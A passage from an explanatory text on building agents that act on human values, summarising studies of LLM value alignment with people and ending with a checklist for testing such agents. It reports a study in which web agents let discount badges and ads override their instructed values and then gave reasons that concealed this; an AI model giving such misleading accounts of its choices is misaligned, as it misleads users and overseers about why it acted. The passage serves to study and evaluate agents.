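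They also checked whether values were linked to the same behaviour in the models as in people, by correlating the two patterns of links. The average correlation was 0.78 for a game about giving to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing which causes to support and 0.39 for helpfulness in general. On helpfulness, the smallest Llama model's pattern was unrelated to the human one.

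These results concern one dominant value at a time, so they don't show whether a model can trade off several values according to their weights. Yehudai and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment where, instead of naming a value, they showed each model a completed questionnaire, which implies a whole profile of priorities. The average correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The correlation stayed high for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.68, but dropped from 0.56 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. A designer who passes a list of weights to a language model should therefore test that model first.

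All the answers came from questionnaires, and the models were very probably trained on text about Schwartz's theory and the studies based on it. Describing what a person who values nature would do is easier than acting that way on a website full of advertisements.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) built copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites and gave four web agents 14 tasks on them, such as booking a flight or buying milk. The instructions included one of 12 values or preferences, or none. In six tasks, some items had badges for discounts, best sellers or popular choices.

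Agents instructed to follow a value used more of the matching search filters and chose more suitable items. Without a stated value, they took the shortest route and leaned towards frugality and conformity. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that discounts and advertisements often overrode the stated values. The agents then searched less and gave reasons that hid the influence of the discount or advertisement. An agent told to care about the environment might pick the item with a discount badge and still justify the choice in environmental terms.

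An agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it chose. A designer can learn more by running the same task with and without the badge, at the same prices. If the choice changes, the badge influenced it, whatever reason the agent gives. In a value tree with fixed effect scores, a badge has no influence unless it changes a score, but a language model that assigns the scores may still assign different ones when the badge is present.

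### A checklist for judging an implementation

1. Hold out situations. Set every adjustable number using one group of people and situations, and test the agent on another. Leave out whole kinds of situation, such as everything involving money, because new scenarios set in the same kitchen are an easy test.

2. Vary one weight at a time and keep everything else fixed. In a weighted sum with fixed scores, raising the weight of health can never make the agent switch to a less healthy meal. If it does, either the program has an error or another rule is interfering. Note the weight at which the winner changes and ask the user whether he would switch there too.

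3. Compare with equal weights and with a random order. If the user's own weights predict his choices no better than equal weights, the effect scores may still be useful, but the test gives no reason to trust the weights. Include actions that are each best on a different value, since almost any weights will pick an action that is best on all of them.

4. Remove activation by fixing each value's activation at its average, then repeat the test. If the agreement with people doesn't fall, the step may only be adding errors. The test needs situations in which different things matter, like the wet morning with and without a meeting. Otherwise even perfect activations would make no difference.

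5. Log every override. Record the top-ranked action, the action the agent took, the rule responsible and the difference in summed utility. Suppose the user approves of 85 of the care robot's 100 dinners, and a veto decided 40 of them. If he approves of all 40, he approves of only 45 of the 60 that the ranking decided. The ranking is then right 75% of the time, not 85%.
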